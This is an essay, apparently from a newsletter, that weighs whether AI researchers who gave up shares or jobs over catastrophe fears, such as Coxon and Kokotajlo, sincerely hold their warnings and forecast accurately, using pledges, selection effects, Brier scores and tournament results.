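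His answer drew ridicule on social media. A few days later he pledged to donate the full value of the shares to AI safety organisations, without naming any, according to an AFP report in The Standard (2026). He has not disclosed how many shares he owns.

The pledge is weaker evidence than the resignation. He made it after people had mocked him for keeping the shares, so he may have made it partly to end the mockery, and he has not yet carried it out. He may be able to do that before OpenAI lists its shares, which it plans to do in 2027. Field (2025), in *OpenAI is finally letting employees donate their equity to charity*, reports that OpenAI had agreed to let current and former employees donate eligible shares. If he gives his away before the listing, that will be much better evidence than the pledge.

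His first answer is consistent with sincere worry about the danger. He thinks AI might kill everyone by the end of the decade, but there could still be a good chance that it won't, and he would then have many years to enjoy the money. The answer does show that he cares about money, so losing his Anthropic shares was probably a sacrifice.

### Pledged shares and early careers

Coxon's pledge is tiny compared with that of Anthropic's seven founders, who all say they will give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. The remaining 20% would then be worth $28 billion, or an average of $4 billion each. Kokotajlo risked a similar share of his wealth, but he would have had about $350,000 left. A percentage is therefore not much better than a dollar figure as a measure of sacrifice, because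 a person's last few million dollars affect their life far more than any billions they have beyond that.

It is also unclear how much of the money will reach recipients. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told KSL that few tech executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". Many Anthropic employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027, so a delay isn't yet a sign of bad faith. Infobae reports that Anthropic adds shares of its own when employees donate theirs, so donors also benefit by directing more money to a cause than they give up.

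But even a pledge that a donor fulfils at once may show generosity and little about whether she fears a catastrophe, since someone who thinks AI is perfectly safe can also give a fortune to charity. Coxon's pledge is better evidence of fear in this respect, because someone who wasn't worried about AI would be unlikely to choose AI safety organisations.

Dario Amodei's earlier pledge has the same limitation. He signed it in 2010, while still a student, promising to give away 10% of his income for the rest of his working life. The pledge was then specifically about poverty in developing countries, so it is decent evidence that he cared about other people before he was rich, but it doesn't show what he thought about AI.

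People who worked on AI safety before it paid well are a better test of sincerity. Yudkowsky has said that he earned very little for years before his current salary. Suppose a programmer earned $50,000 a year in the field for 15 years when she could have earned $150,000 elsewhere, and now earns $600,000 when she could earn $400,000 elsewhere (the figures are invented). She gave up $1.5 million and, ignoring interest, will take seven and a half years to make it back. A critic who looks only at her present salary can correctly say that worrying about AI has made her rich, but that salary doesn't explain why she entered the field when it paid so much less.

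Her early poverty is also evidence only of what she believed 15 years ago. Someone who has since gained a reputation, an organisation and a high salary has more to lose by changing her mind than she did then. How much such interests distort people's judgement of the risk is a separate question from what they gave up.

### Did Coxon reveal anything?

David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, objected on the *All-In* podcast that Coxon had revealed nothing new. According to Amuse on X's account of the argument, Coxon had no memo, data or incident that Anthropic had hidden. When WIRED asked Coxon whether the company was cutting corners, he said, "No, not yet." His complaint was about what competition might later push it to do.

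Coxon largely agrees on the facts. He told WIRED that Anthropic was "far and away the most responsible player" of the two companies he had worked for, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Quits*. He also rejects the word "whistleblower", because he thinks he was only saying in public what AI researchers say to each other in private.

Sacks's point matters because Coxon's lost shares would support a report of something he had seen, such as a skipped safety test, much more strongly than they support a forecast.

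Coxon was at least well placed to know what his colleagues believed. He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that two people still at Anthropic, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, confirmed that AI developers think it could cause human extinction. Such concerns were already public. In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, which Nolan also cites, the typical respondent gave a 5% chance of extinction or something similarly severe.

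The most informative statement of the week arguably came from Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on aligning superintelligence and hadn't resigned. He said the company has no plan yet for making sure that an AI far more capable than people acts as its makers intend, and that it is not clearly on track to get one. Marks added that researchers have no reliable way to align these systems, only methods that nudge them towards better behaviour. Both men's jobs give listeners good reason to take them seriously, without either having to give up his shares.

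Sacks also speculated that Coxon may have joined Anthropic already planning to leave. If so, Coxon never expected to own the shares and can't really be said to have given them up. The newsletter sides with Sacks on most things but concedes that the evidence fits either story. The evidence is a fellowship and a scholarship of roughly $20,000 that Coxon received in 2022 from a programme linked to a major funder of AI safety work. Coxon says he decided to leave on his own and only then asked friends and people in AI safety for advice. He had also spent three years in pretraining against a friend's urging, which makes it slightly less likely that he was a plant.

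### Did the publicity pay him back?

Coxon's post got more than 115 million views within about a day, and a senator and a governor soon cited it. Many people would give up a lot of money for that kind of attention, so critics can say that he gained more than he gave up.

That depends on what Coxon expected, as it does in Kokotajlo's case. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that more senior people had given much the same warning at least four times since 2023, and that none of those warnings had spread as far. Benton had left Anthropic only days earlier without becoming famous. Coxon had almost no online presence and says the response surprised him.

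Suppose, using invented figures, that he saw a 5% chance of becoming famous and valued fame at $1 million. The prospect of fame was then worth $50,000 to him when he resigned. He may since have received the full million, but he couldn't have counted on it, so it can explain very little of his decision.

He probably expected some coverage. According to Amuse on X, the Wall Street Journal published an article about his resignation some 18 minutes before he posted, so someone had spoken to the paper beforehand. Several people who work on AI policy shared his post within minutes. None of this is sinister, since anyone who resigns to warn the public will want to be heard. But his expected benefit was higher than it would be for an unknown person with no audience.

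The Standard also describes the strain that two months of publicity have put on one man, who sometimes stares into space, though he says he feels fine. He intends to work for a nonprofit, which could pay him anything from a small fraction of his old salary to most of it.

The publicity objection will be stronger against the next person who resigns, because she will have seen what happened to Coxon. She might put her chance of becoming famous at 25%, which would make the prospect worth $250,000 on the same assumptions. Giving up the same shares would then be weaker evidence of her sincerity than it was of his.

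### People who agree and stay

Hubinger, who puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%, still works at Anthropic. Critics find this suspicious and say he would leave if he believed his own estimate.

*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hubinger also wrote that he thinks Anthropic is trying its best. If he left, the company would presumably give his job to someone else, who might be worse at it or less worried. His worry may therefore be his reason for staying, so working there doesn't show that he doubts the risk, even though the company is helping to create it.

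That last detail reasonably bothers the critics. Marks says companies keep building partly because of commercial pressure and partly because they fear that less responsible competitors would get there first. Anyone who wants to keep a large salary can use the same argument, whether or not he believes it. Coxon knew the argument well and decided it wasn't good enough. But he and Hubinger seem to disagree about what Anthropic can achieve and what a decent person may take part in, and not much about whether AI could kill everyone.

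Even if the argument for staying were poor, staying would be weak evidence of insincerity, because almost everyone stays. Suppose that 2% of sincere researchers resign in a given year and 0.1% of insincere ones do (invented figures). A listener who starts out 50% sure that a researcher is sincere should become about 95% sure if she resigns, but should drop only to 49.5% if she stays. More than 1,300 employees of the leading AI companies signed a letter in July 2026 calling for tools to slow the pace of automated AI development. It would be strange to conclude from their staying in their jobs that nearly all of them were insincere.

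People also stay in jobs for ordinary reasons. A researcher may believe that his work is dangerous and keep doing it because he has a mortgage, likes his colleagues and doesn't expect his departure to make any difference. Staying may be a moral failing, but it doesn't show that he is lying about the danger, just as smokers aren't lying when they say that smoking causes cancer.

Hubinger may also have given something up by making his statement. He said openly that his employer had no plan for its central safety problem while the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. If he owns shares, as most employees presumably do, he was speaking against his own interest. It is hard to see how "we don't have a plan" would attract investors, even if talk of extinction does. The risk to his job was probably small, since many of his colleagues seem to agree with him.

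A listener who wants better evidence could ask a researcher what would make him leave his company. If he says he will resign unless the company has a plan by a certain date, and it doesn't have one by then, people will learn more from what he does next than from his years of staying.

Coxon's own doubts are a good reason not to read too much into either choice. At Stanford he said he still wasn't convinced he was having more impact than if he had stayed to do safety research, and he didn't rule out going back to an AI company. Ten days later, outside Anthropic's headquarters, he told AFP that there probably wasn't enough time for safety research and that only political action would slow the companies down. He sounded equally frightened of AI both times. If he does go back, he may have changed his mind only about where he can be useful.

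## Whether researchers who gave up income estimate catastrophe accurately

Jacob Coxon and Daniel Kokotajlo very probably believe their warnings, but their estimates could still be far too high or too low. Nobody can score a forecast of human extinction, but several groups have scored people with strong views about AI on their forecasts of smaller events.

### What a direct test would need

A direct test would compare people who gave up income over AI with people who had similar jobs and didn't. Both groups would give probabilities for the same events on the same day, ideally before any of them had thought of leaving. It would have to be clear within a few years whether each event had happened, and the events should include harms as well as technical advances.

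The usual way to score such forecasts is the *Brier score*, which is the average squared difference between the probabilities a forecaster gave and the outcomes. An outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. If a forecaster gives a 70% chance that a government will block the release of an AI model this year, she scores (0.7 − 1)², or 0.09, on that question if it happens and 0.7², or 0.49, if it doesn't. Someone who answers 50% to every question always scores 0.25.

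Because the scoring squares each error, exaggerating worsens a forecaster's expected score. If she believes the probability is 70%, she can expect an average score of 0.21 from saying so and 0.30 from saying 100%. A campaigner who inflates her numbers for the newspapers would therefore have a reason to give her real estimates on the test.

The test would also need many questions. Suppose two forecasters predict a series of unrelated events, each with a 10% chance of happening, and one always says 10% while the other always says 20%. The second forecaster's estimates are double the true chance, but it takes about 144 events before the expected gap between their scores is twice the typical effect of luck. Not many people have resigned over AI, and few of them can have made forecasts on 144 questions about it.

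None of the studies below reports separate results for people who gave up income, so none tests whether those people estimate catastrophe accurately. The studies do show how well worried people have forecast AI, which is the nearest available evidence.

### How worried people have done so far

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people forecast near-term events and long-term threats to humanity. Some were specialists in fields such as AI or nuclear war. The others were *superforecasters*, whom *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes as people with a record of accurate short-term predictions.

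When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. Both groups had underestimated AI. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

| Outcome | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
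| AI's score on MMLU, a set of exam questions | 25% | 7.2% |
| AI's score on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

On the Olympiad question, the two groups' forecasts of 8.6% and 2.3% had Brier scores of 0.84 and 0.95. Both groups would have done much better with a forecast of 50%, which would have scored 0.25.

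The specialists also tended to be more worried about catastrophe. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which is mainly about biological disasters, puts the median superforecaster's estimate at about the 15th to 20th percentile of the specialists' estimates. So the more worried group was less wrong about AI progress but more wrong about clean technology. The specialists' median forecast was that machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024. The superforecasters' median was 0.32 million, and the real figure was 0.01 million. The specialists may have expected faster change in everything, which makes forecasts more accurate only in fields that are changing fast.

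The two groups had nearly identical scores across all the questions. Individual forecasters in both groups did not outperform a simple forecast of no change, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. Forecasting no change scores well on such questions only as long as nothing dramatic happens.

The Institute also checked whether the more accurate participants gave higher or lower estimates of long-term risk. The correlations were all close to zero. Luck has a large effect on scores over 38 questions, so the Institute could have missed a modest link in either direction. Still, these results give no reason to trust participants who gave high estimates more than those who gave low ones, or the reverse.

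Before any of these questions had answers, *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* argued for trusting the lower estimates, partly because participants who gave them were better at predicting what other participants would say. That skill is easier to measure than accuracy about the world, but a person can have it and still predict events badly. In a tournament where nearly everyone underestimated AI, those who best predicted the others' answers about AI would have been predicting mistakes. The paper also cites signs of general pessimism among people with high estimates, though it describes the evidence on track records as scant.

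A later survey covers people closer in outlook to the researchers who resigned. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored the forecasts of 421 people, most of them recruited through the social media posts and newsletter of a group called AI Digest. Three-quarters of them thought there was more than a 10% chance that machines able to do every job better than people would lead to something extremely bad, such as extinction.

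Their median forecasts of technical progress in 2025 were good. They expected the best AI system to solve 40% of the problems in FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test, and it solved 40.7%. They were 7 points too high on a test of software repairs and 20 points too low on a test of cybersecurity. They did worse on AI's effects outside the laboratory:

- They expected three leading AI companies to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of the year, and the figure was $30.4 billion.
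- They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did.
- They gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk that its models could help someone make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons from "medium" to "high", and it did.

People who exaggerate every danger would not have made the last of these mistakes. Epoch AI also compared people who expected such machines by 2030 with people who expected them later, and found no significant difference in accuracy. The comparison doesn't show whether people with higher catastrophe estimates did better or worse, since someone can expect powerful AI soon and think it will be safe.

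The best-known forecast by someone who risked a fortune is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and several colleagues published in April 2025. In it, AI takes over programming and then becomes far more capable than people, both within 2027. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the scenario's first year with what happened and finds that the measurable kinds of progress went at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, a step the scenario put a year away would take about 18 months.

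The AI Futures Project graded its own predictions, but it doesn't seem to have graded them generously. According to the LessWrong version of *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, averaging over individual predictions instead of categories would have given 75%, and the median prediction came true at 84% of the predicted pace. The project preferred the lower figure, from averaging over categories, because it thought this was a better indicator. In a reply on its blog, it also conceded that it had overestimated how much AI was speeding up programmers in early 2025.

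Kokotajlo's scenario, *AI 2027*, predicted faster progress than occurred, while the tournament's participants expected too little. The outcome fell between the tournament's median, which a listener might have taken as the sober view, and the scenario, which might have seemed alarmist.

### From capabilities to catastrophe

Even a perfect record of predicting technical progress would leave most of a catastrophe estimate untested. Suppose two researchers both give a 90% chance that AI will surpass people within 20 years. One thinks there is a 50% chance that such an AI would act against human interests and a 60% chance that nobody could stop it if it did, so her catastrophe estimate is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 27%. The other puts those chances at 5% and 20%, so his estimate is 0.9%. They would make the same predictions about next year's benchmarks and get the same Brier score, although her catastrophe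 estimate is 30 times his.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) defines a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of the world's people within five years. Its panel of AI experts estimated the chance that AI causes one under both slow and rapid AI progress, which partly separates their views on AI's speed from their views on its danger. If progress is slow up to 2030, the median expert gives a 2% chance of such a catastrophe by 2100. If progress is rapid, the median expert gives a 5% chance by 2050 and a 10% chance by 2100.

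Evan Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance of extinction within a decade is well above the typical expert's, even assuming rapid progress, and extinction is a much worse outcome than the one the panel considered. Part of the gap may come from his assumption that governments wouldn't strengthen regulation. The panel wasn't told to assume this, and some of its members expected smaller disasters to prompt protective laws before anything so deadly could happen.

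The panel's median is a useful summary of informed opinion, but it can't show that Hubinger is wrong. Its members have also been slow to anticipate progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the panel forecast the length of the longest software task that AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The median expert forecast was 3.4 hours. On May 8, while the survey was still open, a new model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes.

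A mistake about the speed of progress affects the panel's estimates for each scenario less, because each estimate assumes a particular speed. Someone who thinks rapid progress is 80% likely, and treats slow progress as the only alternative, can combine the panel's figures for 2100 (10% under rapid progress and 2% under slow) to get 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 2%, or 8.4%. But if the experts are wrong about how people or AI systems would behave in a rapid scenario, no benchmark published so far would reveal the error.

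### Resigners can be wrong when the group is right

The people who resign are not a random sample of those who have thought about the danger. Suppose the true chance of catastrophe is 10%, and a large group of researchers estimate it honestly. Their estimates form a bell curve (a normal distribution) centered on 10%, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, so the group as a whole is unbiased. Now suppose that everyone with an estimate above 20% resigns, and nobody else does.

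About 2.3% of the group leaves. The estimates of those who leave average about 21.9%, more than twice the true figure, while the estimates of those who stay average about 9.7%. The people who resign are the ones who overestimated the most, even though nobody lied or reasoned carelessly. Similarly, the winner of an auction for an oil field is often the bidder who most overestimated the oil.

The size of the error depends on how alarmed someone has to be to leave:

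| Estimate above which people resign | Share who resign | Leavers' average | Stayers' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 16% | 17.6% | 8.6% |
| 20% | 2.3% | 21.9% | 9.7% |
| 25% | 0.1% | 26.4% | 10.0% |

A bigger sacrifice can therefore go with a less accurate estimate. If a company raises pay so much that only people who put the chance of catastrophe above 25% are willing to leave, the few who go will impress the public more than people who leave a lower-paying company, but their estimates will be less accurate.

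All this assumes that the estimates differ only because of error, but they might differ because some people know more. Suppose the true chance of catastrophe is 25%, and 980 of a company's 1,000 researchers have seen only public evidence, which suggests 10%. The other 20 have seen the results of an internal test and estimate 25%. They resign, and this time the people who leave are the ones with the accurate estimate. In both cases, an outsider would see roughly a few people leave with estimates above 20% and a large majority stay with estimates near 10%.

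An outsider can look for signs that the researchers who left had better information than those who stayed. If they did, they should be able to say what kind of information it was, even if a contract stops them from giving details, and the stayers' estimates should rise once it comes out. Coxon doesn't fit this case very well, because he said he was only repeating in public what researchers tell each other in private. He may still have understood the shared evidence better than his colleagues did, but his resignation doesn't show that.

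People can also easily discount too heavily for selection. Eli Lifland, who works with Kokotajlo at the AI Futures Project, says that in 2021 he generally assumed people in AI safety were biased towards expecting powerful AI soon, or selected for expecting it. At the time he gave even odds that AI would transform the world by 2060. He moved that date to 2050 after he "badly underestimated" progress on two of the tests in the tournament, and by December 2024 he had moved it to 2032. He was probably right that selection was at work. But someone can know the direction of a bias without knowing its size, and people selected for alarming views may still be closer to the truth than those who discount them.

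Selection also affects the people who stay, beginning when they apply. If everyone in the example with an estimate above 15% refuses to work at an AI company, the estimates of those willing to join average 8.6%. A newspaper that polled the staff would then find them calmer than the evidence justified, even though, again, nobody was being dishonest.

Severin Field's survey of 111 AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), fits this pattern. Field asked them how much they agreed, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), that people generally overstate the catastrophic risks of AI. Industry staff averaged 3.57, academics 3.27 and safety researchers 1.57.

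This may mean that unworried people go into industry, or that working in industry makes people less worried. Field's survey can't distinguish these, and he prefers a third explanation, that the least concerned experts knew least about the arguments for concern. The groups were also small, with 18 people from industry and 10 safety researchers, most of whom came from a single fellowship programme. Only about one in ten of the people he wrote to replied.

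Hiring can also select for high estimates, because safety teams attract people who think the problem is serious. Within one company, the average estimate could be too low among the people who train the models and too high among those who study the models' dangers.

### Whether giving up shares improves judgement

The best argument that a sacrifice makes someone more accurate is that it removes a reason to play down the danger. AI companies pay most of their staff, including the people who decide whether a new model is safe to release, partly in shares. The shares would probably fall if the company stopped releasing models, so anyone who raises an alarm risks losing a lot of money. Some people who worry about AI have therefore argued that companies should pay their risk evaluators entirely in cash.

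The strongest objection to this proposal comes from the theory of costly signals. If an evaluator owns shares and still says that a model is too dangerous to release, her colleagues can see that she is losing money along with them. An evaluator on a cash salary would be less persuasive, and other staff might treat her as an outsider. But a company that acts on its evaluator's findings only when she loses money by reporting them has a badly designed safety process. Ideally, it would decide in advance what to do at each level of risk, and she would only have to measure the level. Owning shares can help her convince people, but that is no reason to think it makes her findings more accurate.

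Paying evaluators in cash doesn't remove every financial motive either. An evaluator who makes herself unpopular can lose her salary, though a few months' pay is a smaller temptation than several million dollars in shares.

It's unclear how much owning shares distorts anyone's estimate of the risk. The Anthropic employee who considered giving away all their equity didn't expect it to improve their judgement much, and the discussion around that comment offers some reasons. Anthropic's employees plan to give a lot of money to similar causes, so an employee who cares about those causes wants the company to prosper whether or not they own shares. The social influence of living in Berkeley or San Francisco, where many AI researchers live, may also be ten times as strong as that of the money. One employee said they had never noticed themselves thinking about the value of their shares when arguing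 internally for something that would cost Anthropic money. Another participant replied, fairly, that people often don't notice what influences them.

Even if the distortion is large, removing it doesn't necessarily make an estimate more accurate. Suppose the true chance of catastrophe is 10%, and a researcher would estimate it correctly if nothing influenced her. Her worried friends push her estimate up by 8 points and her shares pull it down by 6, so she says 12%. When she gives up the shares she says 18%. She now has one bias instead of two, and her estimate is worse. (These figures are invented, and with different ones it would have improved.)

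A better version of the argument concerns the time before she resigned. She came to believe in the danger while she still owned shares, or expected to, which gave her a financial reason to believe the opposite. If owning shares lowers people's estimates, someone who estimates 20% while owning them might have estimated 25% without them. That is a reason to take her more seriously than an equally informed person who was paid to worry. The same reasoning applies to Hubinger if he owns shares, even though he hasn't given them up. But forming a belief against her financial interest doesn't make her better at telling real dangers from imaginary ones.

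A researcher who leaves also gains new reasons to keep her estimate high. If she starts a campaign group, her donors are probably people who think the danger is great, and they may give less if she announces that it has halved. Her reputation depends on having been right to leave. Her new colleagues have mostly chosen the work because they are worried, and colleagues can affect a forecast. Lifland, for example, says that his expected date for powerful AI moved from 2038 to 2035 in the first half of 2024 at least partly because he had spent a lot of time around people who expected it sooner. That may have been a reasonable response to their arguments, but he would probably have moved the other way if he had spent those months among sceptics.

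A researcher who gave up all her own shares in the AI industry still has a stake in Anthropic's success if she works at a safety organisation that expects large gifts from people whose wealth is in Anthropic shares.

### Kokotajlo's forecasts before and after

Cognitive dissonance theory suggests that sacrifice strengthens belief. If so, Kokotajlo should have kept his forecasts or made them more alarming after he left OpenAI in April 2024. He has published enough dated forecasts to check this, though they concern when AI will become powerful, not how likely it is to cause a catastrophe.

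The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists his and Lifland's median dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can match the best human experts at almost any mental work. A forecaster's median date is the date by which they think AGI has a 50% chance of arriving.

| When they gave the forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
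|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| Around the end of 2024 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| Summer 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | About 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Kokotajlo's forecast for AGI didn't change for roughly the first nine months after he left OpenAI. Every revision after that moved the date later, by about three and a half years in total. In February 2024 he thought AGI was a little over three years away, and by January 2026 he thought it was almost five years away. He became less alarmed about the date, the opposite of what the simple version of the entrenchment claim predicts.

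His largest moves towards alarm came years before he risked anything. The AI Futures Project infers from his answers to a forecasting question that his median was around 2070 in 2018 and 2050 in early 2020. It was 2030 by November 2020 and 2027 by December 2022. He had therefore held the 2027 forecast for more than a year when he refused to sign in 2024, so the sacrifice does not explain it.

He has since shortened his timelines as well. The AI Futures Project subtitled its April 2026 forecast "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!", which implies that the dates had moved earlier. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that the group's timelines "got slightly shorter" again. These later changes are hard to read as entrenchment, because they followed a long run of moves toward later dates and came with changes to a published model.

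Lifland is a useful comparison because he isn't known to have made a similar sacrifice. Between April 2025 and January 2026, when both men were reacting to much the same news, Lifland's median moved later by about three and a half years and Kokotajlo's by about two and a half. They started from different dates and gave different weight to the model they had built together, which can explain the one-year gap without assuming that Kokotajlo's losses made him reluctant to move his median.

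Leaders of apocalyptic groups also postpone their dates, as Leland Jensen did in Montana after each failed prediction. But Kokotajlo began postponing his two years before 2027, and he gave reasons that others could examine, including an argument by Lifland and another researcher about the gap between doing well on benchmarks and doing real work. He had also always put half of his probability on dates after 2027, so if that year passes without AGI, it won't refute what he said in 2024.

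He is also a poor test of entrenchment because he kept his shares in the end, so he never had to live with the thought that he had lost them for nothing. He did give up his job, but his forecasting group's reputation depends partly on changing its mind in public when the evidence changes. Someone who had lost 85% of her family's wealth and then gone to work for a campaign group would be under more pressure to stay alarmed.

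Selection could also hide entrenchment. If people tend to resign when they are unusually worried, their estimates should drift back down afterwards, as a patient who sees the doctor on his worst day will usually feel better within a week. Sacrifice might slow that drift without stopping it. One person's record can't show how much his estimate would have changed if he had given up nothing.

Kokotajlo's past forecasts can show something about his skill. In 2021, before he joined OpenAI, he published a description of how AI would develop over the next five years. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says that he got nearly all of it right. The praise comes from someone who co-wrote *AI 2027* with him, but the article also lists his mistakes. He expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in the middle of 2024 and AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but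 both happened in late 2022. He also predicted a rise in AI-generated propaganda that didn't happen.

One wrong guess about propaganda is far too little to show that he overestimates harm in general. Testing that would require a few dozen of his dated forecasts about possible damage from AI, and a similar set from colleagues who kept their jobs.
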